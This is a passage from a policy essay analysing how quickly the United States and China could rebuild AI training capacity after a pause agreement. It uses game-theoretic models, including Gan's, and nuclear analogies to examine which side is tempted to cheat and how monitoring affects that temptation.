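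A later cut-off would favour China more. The commentary *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* warns that the United States would be much more vulnerable if China became independent of Taiwan's factories first. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei makes 1 million to 1.5 million H100-equivalents a month. At that rate it could supply the smaller run in a month or less after the restart delay, while an American industry still limited to 58,000 a month would take four months. The size of the plants outside Taiwan in 2030 may therefore matter more to American planners than Nvidia's present lead.

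### The gap in model capability

These times measure how soon each country could carry out the same amount of computation, which is not the same as how soon it could build an equally capable model, because American and Chinese laboratories start with different knowledge.

Epoch AI has compared the two countries' models using its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has varied between four and 14 months, so the gap on the day an agreement takes effect may be far from the average.

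More recent evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. But it also finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate an 8-point gap is a delay of almost seven months.

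The two figures can differ because progress comes in steps. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 explains that an American model rarely has exactly the same score as the Chinese one, and that using the nearest American model above or below makes the gap too long or too short. scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth trend line to each country's models and measure the distance between the lines, which is sensible if both countries have released enough models to give a stable trend.

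Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites Stanford's estimate that the top American and Chinese models are only 2.7 per cent apart. That gap is hard to convert into time, because a few per cent could represent weeks or a year of work depending on the test. The range of four to 14 months is more useful for estimating reconstitution time, and seven months is a reasonable central figure.

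Part of this gap reflects better methods, which reduce the computation needed. If the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a laboratory whose methods are seven months behind needs about 1.9 times as much for the same result. This would almost double China's training time after a shallow limit. After a limit that had scrapped the chips, the time needed to accumulate computation would rise by a smaller factor, about 1.4, because it grows with the square root of the computation required. China's range for the smaller run would then be 11 to 27 months instead of 10 to 22. This probably overstates the effect, since American models are ahead partly because they had more computing power. The difference in methods could also shrink during an agreement if Chinese laboratories kept learning from American work.

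Two countries that rebuilt equally fast could therefore still get different results. If each took ten months to regain its own former level, the United States would also regain its old lead. If they reached the same level in the same month, the one with more factories would soon move ahead. Suppose American plants reopened about three months late, so both countries completed the smaller run together. Six months later, the United States would have accumulated about 90 times the original computation and China about 7 times, assuming Nvidia's and Huawei's 2026 output. The United States would also have many more chips to run its models, so it could use them for far more work.

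## Would the faster rebuilder break an agreement in a crisis?

The United States would probably rebuild sooner than China after most limits, as long as Taiwan kept supplying it with chips. In a crisis, that lead would make a race less frightening for Washington, but it would also let Washington wait, because the United States could start after China and still finish first. Waiting looks like the better choice if the United States could count on noticing a Chinese restart in time. If it couldn't, or if it expected to lose its lead soon, it would be much more tempted to break the agreement.

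### Schelling's race to rearm

Schelling wrote that in a world without nuclear weapons, "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis." If a major war looked likely, every government would have to assume that the others were about to rearm, so each would hurry to do so first, in secret or in the open. The first to obtain a few weapons could use them against its enemy's laboratories and stockpiles while demanding surrender, or threaten a nuclear attack unless the enemy let inspectors in to find and disable its programme. Either side could call this self-defence. Governments would therefore keep their rebuilding plans on high alert and choose their targets in advance.

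This argument holds even if both sides rebuild equally fast, but unequal speed strengthens it for the faster side. In the earlier example, state A needs 9 months to rebuild and state B needs 15, so if A started a race, it would give up the agreement but probably still finish first.

Replying to Schelling in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, Bollfrass (2009) argued that the urge to strike first is far from irresistible. He reasoned that although a handful of nuclear weapons can destroy cities, wars end when armies lose. Governments that had agreed to disarm would have accepted this and arranged a swift conventional response to any violation. He also expected relations between the great powers to improve before they gave up their weapons. This may not hold for AI, since the United States and China might sign an agreement out of fear of the technology while still distrusting each other. Whether the urge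 to strike first can be resisted depends on how much a short lead is worth, which is harder to judge for AI than for a few bombs.

### The value of waiting

An illustrative calculation shows how A's speed can encourage both racing and patience. Suppose both states prefer the agreement even to winning a race, and losing is five times as bad for them as winning. A is sure to win an open race, so B can win only by starting in secret and going unnoticed for at least six months.

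If A starts a race, it loses 1 unit compared with keeping the agreement. If A waits, it loses nothing as long as B complies, 1 unit if B cheats and A notices in time, and 5 if A notices too late. If B starts in secret, it loses 1 unit if the attempt works and 5 if it fails. If B waits, it loses 5 if A breaks the agreement and nothing otherwise. The table shows how strongly each side must suspect the other of breaking the agreement before it does better by moving first.

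| Chance that A notices too late | A moves first if it thinks B will cheat with a probability above | B moves first if it thinks A will break out with a probability above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 71% | 92% |
| 50% | 33% | 60% |

With perfect detection, A has reason to move first only if it is certain that B will cheat. If detection is no better than a coin toss, A has reason to move first once it sees a one-in-three chance that B will cheat. B needs a stronger suspicion than A in both lower rows, because a secret start often fails and leaves B in a race that it loses. The faster side can therefore be tempted to cheat too.

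Each state's suspicion might also increase the other's, since B has more to fear from an A that would act on a one-in-three chance. Schelling described a similar spiral as the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, although the political scientist Robert Powell has argued that rational adversaries would not fall into it. A crisis could change what the states want, too. If a war over Taiwan seemed close and A came to prefer winning a race to keeping the agreement, it would move first even if it did not suspect B.

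### The side about to lose ground

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should be some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives two main reasons why rational governments might fail to reach one. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it. Or they may find such a settlement but be unable to commit to keeping it.

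Fearon uses the second problem to explain preventive war. Suppose A will be stronger next year. It can promise not to use its new strength to demand more, but nobody can enforce the promise. B is still fairly strong today, so it compares fighting now with the poor bargain it will have to accept later. B may attack even if neither side misjudges the other and B doesn't expect A ever to attack it.

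Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that first-strike advantages work in much the same way. A state that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to strike first, and so shifts power towards the opponent. In general, he finds that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power is larger than the surplus the two sides would save by not fighting. In one version of his model, war destroys a share *d* of whatever is in dispute, and A's chance of winning is about to rise by Δ. If both states care enough about the future, B fights now when:

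Δ > *d* ÷ (1 − *d*)

If a war would destroy a fifth of the stakes, a shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough to give B a reason to start one. If it would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough, because a probability cannot rise by more than 100 points. A nuclear war between the United States and China would surely destroy more than half, so on this reasoning B would have no cause to start one deliberately. But a secret restart or an act of sabotage would involve much smaller losses and might still seem worthwhile.

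A constant difference in rebuilding speed does not shift power while both sides comply. Once a race looks likely, B is about to lose ground, so it has a reason to act before the race becomes open. But A could also be about to lose ground if its speed advantage were shrinking. During a long agreement, American owners might let their empty data centres decay while Chinese firms built more chip plants. If officials in Washington expected China to become the faster rebuilder by 2032, they might prefer to restart in 2030.

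Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether states would go to war to secure the advantages of AI or to deny them to a rival. When two states rebuild at different speeds, the faster one would more often want to secure those advantages, while the slower one would more often want to deny them to its rival.

Historical evidence suggests that such pressures usually don't cause war on their own. Before the First World War, German leaders took greater risks because they feared Russia's growing army. But Fearon notes that they still hoped Russia would back down in July 1914, so the preventive motive alone does not explain the war. He is more sceptical that first-strike advantages cause wars by themselves, since Europe's leaders had lived in peace for years with the same military technology. Similarly, if both governments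 knew about a gap in rebuilding speed when they signed, it would probably not cause the agreement to break down later unless something else changed.

### What the slower side could do

If B started rebuilding in secret, a hidden reserve of chips would let it finish sooner, so it would have to hide the work for less time. Schelling expected even responsible governments to hide bomb material, because they would assume others were doing the same. He remarked that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in his freezer. Chips take up more room, but they use no electricity in storage, and a copy of a model's weights is easier to hide than plutonium. B might keep such a reserve only as insurance, but if A found it, A would probably see it as preparation for a breakout.

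B could also seek an early settlement, either by conceding something in the dispute behind the crisis while A was still unready or by proposing that both sides resume development together. Schelling suggested a similar arrangement for nuclear weapons, a crash "rearmament agreement" under which each side would build a small arsenal and accept the inspections that had verified disarmament. An AI version would require A to rebuild more slowly than it could, and B to trust A to keep to that pace.

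B would also have to be careful about what it conceded. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland that Stalin apparently considered necessary for defending Leningrad. According to Fearon, the Finns were reluctant largely because they thought Stalin would use the islands to press for more. Giving up chip plants would similarly make B slower and less able to resist the next demand. Powell finds that a series of small concessions need not lead to war, but a concession that abruptly changes the balance can. B could therefore concede more safely on trade, for example, than on its latent base.

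B might also let A win. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of RAND suggests that China might let the United States develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) first and then try to make better use of it. (AGI here means AI that can do a broad range of important tasks better or more efficiently than people.) Espionage would then be more useful to China than an attack. If B could tolerate coming second, it would have much less incentive to cheat.

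### Deterrence by sabotage

B could also try to slow A down. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose making such interference the basis of deterrence. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. States would not bid for AI dominance because they would expect rivals to disable the project. The means would range from covertly degrading a training run to physically destroying a data centre.

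States have attacked dangerous programmes before. The Allies sabotaged Germany's nuclear work during the Second World War, and the United States and Israel later used cyberattacks against Iran's. In the early 1960s American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. In a rebuilding race, B would only need to delay A. If both had started together, a delay of more than six months would let B finish first.

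The main objection is that the threat is hard to believe. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr points out that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also sees no obvious threshold for an attack, and doubts that intelligence about the rival's progress would be good enough to justify a war. Two governments living under such threats would watch each other with near-paranoia and could easily misread what they saw.

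An agreement would answer part of this objection. Its limits on computing would set a threshold, inspectors could improve the intelligence, and there would be fewer targets with most chips gone. Miles Brundage, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, also thinks it matters whether a government threatens force over a breach of well-defined rules or without any rules to refer to. But an agreement would not solve the problem, raised by Mazarr, that a state that finished before the attack might be able to prevent it. If B needed longer than A's nine months to find the project and decide to strike, its threat would give A a reason to hurry.

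A threat to retaliate in kind may not deter B much either, because B loses less than A if both sides' projects are destroyed. Mueller compares a state that is losing the race to a chess player who would gladly trade a rook for the opponent's queen. To deter B, A would probably have to threaten something B valued more than its AI programme, which would carry a greater risk of escalation.

### How much a short lead is worth

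A six-month lead could matter a great deal if AI took over AI research. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that even a tenfold acceleration would fit a decade of development into a year. At that rate, six months would bring five years of progress at the ordinary pace. They imagine that such a lead might produce a cyberweapon able to destroy a country's critical infrastructure, or a way to locate the submarines that carry its nuclear missiles. If B believed this, coming second would be very hard to accept.

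In Kreps and colleagues, Fearon returns to the subject and doubts that AI could give one nuclear-armed state this kind of power over another. To disarm its opponent, the attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads almost simultaneously, without having tested the operation. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or hide weapons in places the attacker had not considered. Even a brilliantly designed new weapon would have to be manufactured, and forces would have to be trained to use it. Mueller similarly expects large economies and armed forces to take more than a few years to absorb AGI.

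This is a strong argument that neither the United States nor China would be conquered if it finished six months late, but it is less reassuring about smaller stakes. Fearon accepts that better AI targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A crisis over Taiwan could also strain the AI agreement, and a lead too short to decide a world war might still seem long enough to decide that crisis.

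Leaders' expectations could matter more than the true value of a lead. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts currently see the competition as gradual and do not expect a sudden strategic defeat. If that view lasted, China would have little reason to panic even if it were the slower rebuilder. But the experts hold that view while both countries are free to develop AI, and the two governments would presumably make an agreement only if they had become more alarmed.

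### What each side can see

A's lead in rebuilding time is also the time it has to respond if the other side secretly starts rebuilding. By the earlier estimates, the United States would have 3 to 13 months if the agreement had scrapped the chips, but perhaps only two weeks if the agreement had only stopped training and China could use its best chips together.

Cheating is also hardest to see under shallow limits. A data centre that secretly resumes training may look much the same from above as one serving customers. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in Kreps and colleagues, argue that states could verify limits on AI only through inspections intrusive enough to expose military and commercial secrets. If the governments refused such inspections, shallow limits could leave A with both the least time to respond and the least chance of seeing B start.

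Visible preparations can cause trouble too. According to Schelling, Cold War strategists wanted emergency measures to be either invisible, so that they would not alarm the enemy, or so obvious that the enemy could tell when nobody was taking them. A would face the same problem if it recalled its engineers or moved chips out of storage during a crisis. B might think the race had begun if A did this openly, but if A did it quietly, B could never be sure that the race had not begun.

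### What each side can attack

If facilities are easy to attack, each side gains more by moving first. Arrangements that delay a restart could increase this advantage. Schelling worried about proposals to store warheads away from their missiles, because an enemy could then disable a weapon by hitting the warhead, the missile or the route between them. An agreement that stored chips away from data centres would have a similar weakness. B could attack the chip store, the empty data centre or its power supply, and any of these might delay A by months.

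As the slower side, China could also threaten to blockade Taiwan. This may be more credible than a threat to attack hundreds of sites in the United States, because China could carry it out without attacking American territory. But a blockade could trigger the war that the governments were trying to avoid.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend making the AI industry more resilient, whoever is ahead. Spare capacity and hardened sites would reduce the gain from a first strike and give both sides more time to think. But these measures are expensive, and an attacker can look for whatever remains weak. Concealing a site also protects it, but would make it easier for a government to hide a breakout.

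Better protection could also undermine deterrence by sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, only the threat of a missile strike would remain. B would then have to choose between allowing A to finish and starting a war.

### When both expect to win

In early 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked immediately. As Fearon points out, the two estimates added up to more than 100 per cent, which helped to cause the war. Russia offered few concessions because it didn't think Japan would dare to fight. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved, but it could not reveal its plans without losing the advantage of surprise.

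The same could happen with rebuilding speed. Suppose Washington thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of finishing first and Beijing thinks its own chance is 50 per cent. If each wants a share of the disputed stakes equal to its estimate, minus what a race would cost it, both demands can be met only if their combined costs are at least 30 per cent of the stakes. Both governments could hold these beliefs in good faith. American officials might focus on chip production, where their lead is huge, and Chinese officials on electricity and construction workers.

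China might also have smuggled chips that it could not reveal without losing them to inspectors. The United States might have a restart plan that would be easier to sabotage once China knew about it. Either government might exaggerate its speed to deter the other, so even a truthful warning would do little to convince.

The next table shows how beliefs could affect behaviour when A is in fact faster.

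| A believes | B believes | Likely behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| A is faster | A is faster | A can wait if it trusts its detection. B considers secrecy, sabotage or a settlement |
| A is faster | B is faster | Both expect to win an open race, so neither offers much |
| B is faster | A is faster | Both fear an open race, and each may start early in secret |
| B is faster | B is faster | A behaves like the slower side and may cheat first |

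Accurate beliefs would prevent the mistakes in the last three rows, but in the first row B would still have the commitment problem that Fearon and Powell describe. Inspectors could therefore help prevent those mistakes by counting chips and plants, but B would still fear what A would do with its lead.

A crisis might not correct mistaken beliefs either. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders who faced a stubborn opponent concluded that they were more likely to lose a war than they had thought. They tended to revise their view of the opponent's resolve instead. If China refused to back down, American officials might decide that it was more determined than they had expected, without considering that it could rebuild faster.

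## What does a formal model say about which side is tempted to cheat?

In Gan's model of a pause between two countries, the temptation to cheat depends on how the agreement divides power and how each side expects to fare in a race. The weaker side is harder to deter if the agreement preserves the balance of power that a race would produce, because the weaker side has more to win, but the stronger side is harder to deter if the agreement treats unequal sides equally.

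In the earlier example of states that rebuild in 9 and 15 months, neither state wanted to break out unless it feared that the other would. Gan instead assumes that each country would gain from a successful breakout even if it trusted its rival completely. The two countries are a leader, which has the more capable AI models, and a follower. The leader need not be the faster rebuilder, although the United States would probably be both after most limits.

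### Four outcomes

Each country either pauses or advances. It cooperates if both pause, breaks out if it alone advances, races if both advance, and waits if only its rival advances. Gan gives survival a value of 1 and complete strategic control a further value of 4, and assumes that the two countries would each get half of that control in a race. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. A catastrophe destroys the benefits but not the costs, so:

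payoff = chance of avoiding catastrophe × (1 + 4 × share of control) − cost

| Outcome for one country | Risk of catastrophe | Share of control | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 10% | half | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 |
| Break out | 20% | all | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 |
| Race | 40% | half | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 |
| Wait | 20% | none | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

Without inspections, each country does better by advancing than by pausing, whatever its rival does. It gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the rival pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the rival advances. Both therefore advance and get 1.0 each, although both would get 2.5 by pausing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the two countries need an agreement with inspections to escape it.

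Inspections help only if the country that discovers cheating would respond. In this model it would, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting is worth 0.6. The numbers are illustrative, and Gan says there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and control.

### How long the follower needs to catch up

The follower's catch-up time depends on the speed of its own research, *a*, the gap in capability when the leader stops, *G*, and the share of the remaining gap that it closes each month by absorbing the leader's discoveries, *δ*. If *a* stays constant:

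catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *δ*, where *u* = *δG* ÷ *a*

The ratio *u* compares absorption with the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. If *u* is 3.9 and the follower closes about 13 per cent of the gap each month through absorption, catching up takes ln(4.9) ÷ 0.13, or about 12 months. A follower that started at the same speed but got no help from the leader's discoveries would need about 6 months, because its progress would not slow as the gap closed.

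Gan takes the follower's lag of 4 to 8 months and the catch-up time of roughly 12 months from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Both are judgements, and together they determine what share of the follower's progress must come from the leader through absorption. Nobody has measured this share for China. It would have to be 94 per cent with a lag of 4 months and 58 per cent with a lag of 8 months. For the 6-month lag in Gan's main example, the full model gives 81 per cent.

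In the full model, *a* also rises during the pause as computing power grows, which is why the response window shrinks. Research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so quadrupling the number of chips doubles it. Unlike the shifts in power that Powell describes, this one leaves the visible gap between the two countries unchanged.

### What deterrence costs

Gan's inspectors find a secret programme at random, and more monitoring raises the average number of findings per month. If they find it within the response window, the other side restarts and the cheat gets the race payoff. If they don't, the cheat gets the breakout payoff. A country complies when this gamble is worth no more than cooperating, which requires:

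monitoring needed = temptation ÷ response window

temptation = ln[(breakout − race) ÷ (cooperate − race)]

With the payoffs above, the temptation is ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5), or 0.383. The response window is 12 months at the start of the pause, so deterrence requires a detection rate of 0.032 a month. At this low rate, a secret programme would run for 31 months on average before anyone found it, and the chance of finding it within the window would be only 32 per cent. Even so, the cheat's expected payoff would be 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 = 2.5, the same as for complying.

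Each country also has a limit on what it will pay. Cooperating is worth 1.5 more than racing, and Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27 for each finding per month, so neither country will pay for more than 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.056. Deterrence becomes too expensive when the response window falls below a critical length:

critical window = temptation ÷ most monitoring both will pay for = 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 = 6.89 months

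The follower's catch-up time drops below 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the pause, long before the five years in Plan A are over. Inspectors could still deter cheating at month 24, but cooperation would be worth only 0.7 after paying for them, and both countries would prefer to race.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
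| Monitoring costs twice as much | never starts |
| The leader needs 1 month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs 2 months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every 3 months instead of 6 | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |

Matching safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer without making a breakout more rewarding. To reflect this, Gan cuts the assumed 10 per cent risk under cooperation by about a third, which raises the payoff from 2.5 to 2.6.

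Restart delays greatly affect how long the agreement lasts. The earlier estimate was that the United States would need 1 to 3 months of preparation to resume training after a halt. A delay of 3 months would end Gan's agreement at about month 7, and one of more than 5.1 months would prevent it from starting. Rebuilding would take longer than that if the chips were scrapped, but scrapping them would slow the follower too, so these dates don't apply to a limit that deep.

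Deterrence of this kind would probably not satisfy a cautious government. When monitoring is just sufficient to deter a breakout, an attempt still has a 68 per cent chance of success. Even the most monitoring that both countries would pay for at the start leaves a 51 per cent chance, and reducing it to 10 per cent would take more than three times that much. Gan also finds that racing remains an equilibrium after both countries sign, since a country that expects its rival to advance will advance too.

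### A follower with more computing power

Gan next makes the follower rely more on its own research while keeping it six months behind the leader. The table compares the speed of the follower's own research with that of the leader's at the same level of capability.

| Follower's research speed relative to the leader's | Catch-up time at the start, in months | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
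|---|---|---|
| 0.13 (main example) | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 0.27 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 0.42 | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.71 | 6.0 | never starts |
| 1.00 (equal computing power) | 4.4 | never starts |

A follower that is six months behind but has equal computing power catches up in less than six months, because the leader made the same progress earlier with fewer chips. Deterring this follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could begin, but Gan's formula implies that it would last only about five months.

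China may belong further down this table than the main example suggests. A research speed of 0.13 corresponds to only 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power, but China has about a seventh of the American stock of chips. By the square-root rule, that gives a speed of 0.38, which would put the last month between 2.5 and 8. This probably overstates China's speed, since its chips are varied, scattered and often poorly suited to training. Still, the 12-month catch-up time seems too favourable to the United States. Gan also assumes that both countries' computing power grows at the same rate. If China's share of the world's chips grew during the agreement, the window would shrink faster than in the model.

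If two countries had equally good models, neither would need time to catch up, so any secret advance would put the cheating country ahead at once. An agreement could then hold only if a short lead did not matter. If a lead becomes decisive after 12 months of full-speed progress, cooperation can last until month 12.4. If 9 months are enough, cooperation ends at month 5.7, and if 6 months are enough, it cannot begin.

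### When the leader expects to win more

A leader with a head start would probably expect more than half of the control in a race. Raising its expected share to 55 per cent brings the last month forward from 18.9 to 10.8, and raising it to 60 per cent brings it forward to 2.9, in both cases because of the follower.

Gan gives each side the same share under cooperation as in a race. With a 60–40 division, the follower gets 0.9 × 2.6 − 0.2 = 2.14 by cooperating and 0.6 × 2.6 − 0.8 = 0.76 by racing. A successful breakout still gives it everything, worth 3.2. Its temptation therefore rises to ln(2.44 ÷ 1.38), or 0.57. Its smaller gain from cooperating also reduces the monitoring burden it will accept to 1.38 ÷ 27 = 0.051. Its critical window is therefore about 11.2 months, and its catch-up time falls below that after less than three months.

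On the same assumptions, the leader's critical window is only about 3.7 months. The leader already has 60 per cent of the control, so a breakout would gain it only the remaining 40 per cent. If rebuilding speed gave the United States better prospects in a race, and the agreement reflected those prospects, China would be the side more tempted to cheat.

### When an agreement treats unequal sides equally

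An agreement could divide control differently from a race. Equal quotas for chips or equal rights to the benefits of AI might give each country half of the control, even if the stronger side expected 60 per cent in a race. The following calculation, which is not Gan's, changes only the shares under cooperation in the main example.

| | Stronger side | Weaker side |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, with half each | 2.5 | 2.5 |
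| Race, with a 60–40 division | 0.6 × 3.4 − 0.8 = 1.24 | 0.6 × 2.6 − 0.8 = 0.76 |
| Break out | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Gain from cooperating instead of racing | 1.26 | 1.74 |
| Temptation | ln(1.96 ÷ 1.26) = 0.442 | ln(2.44 ÷ 1.74) = 0.338 |
| Critical window | 0.442 ÷ 0.0467 = 9.5 months | 0.338 ÷ 0.0467 = 7.2 months |

Both critical windows use the stronger side's limit on monitoring, 1.26 ÷ 27 = 0.0467, because both countries have to pay and the stronger side gains less. The stronger side is now harder to deter because it gives up a good position in the race in exchange for terms that don't reflect it, while the weaker side gets better terms than it could expect to win.

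Small changes in an agreement's terms change which country is more tempted to cheat. If a race would go 60–40 in favour of the stronger side, both sides are equally tempted when the agreement divides control about 52–48 in that side's favour, and each then has a critical window of 7.7 months. If the stronger side's share is larger than that, the weaker side is harder to deter, and if it is smaller, the stronger side is.

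The country that is harder to deter is not necessarily the one that ends the agreement. Gan assumes that the follower always has 12 months to answer a secret advance by the leader. If the stronger side is the leader, that is longer than the 9.5 months needed, so the equal agreement lasts until the follower's catch-up time falls below 7.2 months, at about month 17. If computing growth also shrinks the leader's window, as in one of Gan's variations, the leader ends the agreement at month 5.5. Under 60–40 terms, the agreement fails earlier, at month 2.9, so equal terms could make an agreement last longer even though they increase the leader's temptation to cheat.

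Equal terms fail if the race is too one-sided. With Gan's numbers, a country that expects to get less than a third of the control in a race would rather wait than restart, because racing is expensive and raises the risk of catastrophe. Its threat to respond would then not be credible. The stronger side could expect 3.2 by advancing unopposed, so it would have no reason to accept 2.5 under equal terms.

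Even mistaken expectations can shorten cooperation. Washington and Beijing might both expect to rebuild first. Suppose each believes that it would get 60 per cent of the control in a race. Equal terms would then give each less than it expects from racing. Each would need a critical window of 9.5 months, and cooperation would end at about month 9 instead of month 18.9, although neither country's actual strength had changed.

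### What the dates depend on

Gan's paper is a single-author preprint. Anyone can check the payoffs and critical windows by hand, but the falling catch-up times come from a simulation with assumed inputs, so the direction of the effects is more reliable than the estimates in months.

The leader's window is one of the weakest inputs. Gan derives the follower's window from the catch-up model but assumes 12 months for the leader's. If a secret programme run by the leader also gets faster as computing power grows, and 12 months of full-speed progress would be decisive, the main agreement ends at month 12.4. If the leader would have to complete its development to win a decisive advantage, the agreement still ends at month 18.9. Ideally, a model of which side is tempted to cheat would derive both windows in the same way.

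It is also unclear what should count as a successful breakout. Gan counts one as successful once the follower overtakes the leader's frozen models. But in the simulation, even if the leader waits out the whole 36-month pause while the follower advances, the leader restarts with more research capacity and still surpasses human scientists first, at month 39.6. The follower would therefore have little reason to cheat unless it could use its temporary lead, perhaps to win a crisis over Taiwan.

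The payoffs assume milder risks than the simulation behind the catch-up times. In that simulation, racing carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe and a 36-month mutual pause carries 2.3 per cent. At those odds, the leader would rather wait than resume racing, even after discovering a breakout, so monitoring could not deter the follower at first. Safety research during the pause would make the leader's threat to race believable after 6.1 months, and cooperation could then hold until month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where developing AI at full speed carries a 25 per cent risk, cooperation would barely begin, because the countries would gain too little to justify inspections. An agreement therefore requires a race dangerous enough to make inspections worthwhile, but not so dangerous that the leader would refuse to resume it if the follower cheated.

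In Gan's model, governments do not choose how many chips to build and cannot renegotiate when the window gets short. A real agreement could tighten inspections over time or set an earlier date for both sides to restart. Because the model's dates depend on growing computing power, it is most useful for a pause that leaves chips and factories in place, and much less useful for one that removes them.

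### Other evidence on who takes risks

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that share a risk of disaster, which grows as the leading firm moves further beyond what safety research can handle. If the risk is high enough, slowing down is in the firms' own interest and no treaty is necessary. In the cooperative pattern they study, the follower races to catch up while the leader may pause. The follower's racing is not cheating here, although it would break the agreement in Gan's model. Fudenberg and Koh agree with Gan that secrecy makes racing more attractive, because the longer a firm can hide its progress, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China, although governments care about more than profit.

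A laboratory experiment gives some support to the idea that the side that is behind is more tempted to cheat. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired participants in a repeated game. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps but added a risk of a costly setback. Players who were behind tended to choose the unsafe option more often. However, this finding was exploratory, and the effect of race position was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The results supported neither of the hypotheses that the researchers had registered in advance. Players responded more consistently to an opponent's last unsafe choice, which suggests that visible cheating might provoke cheating by either side.

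*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states that are already racing, so there is no agreement to break. Each state divides its effort between speed and safety, depending on what it knows about its rival. If both states know they are far apart in capability, they compete less and invest more in safety. If they know they are close, both cut back on safety to get ahead. In the limiting case where the better performer always wins, the leader's investment in safety equals the gap in capability divided by the harm of losing to the rival, up to a maximum of 1. With a gap of 0.3 and a harm of 0.9, the leader invests 0.33 and the laggard 0.03.

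Gan also finds that close rivals are dangerous, in this case because they leave each other too little time to respond. In a model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, letting states see each other's capabilities reduces the risk of disaster unless a small lead is very likely to decide the race, in which case it can raise the risk. Inspectors sent to verify an AI agreement would inevitably reveal something about how close the two countries were. If the agreement then collapsed and both governments thought a lead of a few months would decide the outcome, that knowledge could make the race more reckless.

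## Would the faster rebuilder accept deeper limits, and on what terms?

A state that can rebuild quickly loses less if its rival breaks an agreement, so it can give up more when it signs. On this reasoning, the United States could accept deeper limits on frontier AI than China could. But the safest terms for the United States would be to give up things it can replace quickly, such as chips, while keeping the factories that make them, and China would have good reasons to refuse those terms.

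### The ability to rebuild as insurance

Nuclear strategists worked out this argument first. Ford uses the term "countervailing reconstitution" for a policy of keeping the means to make nuclear weapons after giving up the weapons. If a rival started rearming, or turned out to have hidden some warheads, a government with this policy could rearm too. It could feel safe without a standing arsenal as long as it could count on having one in time.

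People who agreed on little else supported versions of this idea. Jonathan Schell, who campaigned to abolish nuclear weapons, argued in 1984 that a state that rearmed would gain little because others would quickly do the same, so that "factory would deter factory". Ted Gold and Rich Wagner, two defence-industry consultants, suggested in 1990 that smaller standing forces would be enough if industry brought new weapons close to deployment and held them there. Kahn liked the idea because it would discourage cheating, since a Soviet leader thinking of breaking a treaty would have to expect an arms race against an opponent that was ready for one.

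In AI, this reasoning favours the faster side. Suppose that states A and B, with their rebuilding times of 9 and 15 months, would each discover the other's secret restart after 3 months and respond at once. If B cheated, A would still finish first, in month 12, and B would finish in month 15. If A cheated, it would finish in month 9 and B in month 18, leaving B behind for nine months. A would be behind for that long only if it took 15 months to discover B's project. A can therefore accept weaker inspections than B, or deeper cuts under the same inspections.

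The capacity to rebuild offers protection only while it lasts. Ford warns, partly from the experience of the American nuclear weapons complex since the Cold War, that a rebuilding programme could lose knowledge and staff and decay over time. He still thinks the idea can help governments make further reductions, even if complete abolition proves unworkable. In AI, such decay would be less of a problem if chip plants stayed open, so the insurance argument is most convincing for a limit that scraps chips but keeps the factories. A limit that also closed the factories would remove the insurance.

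### Why the slower side might refuse

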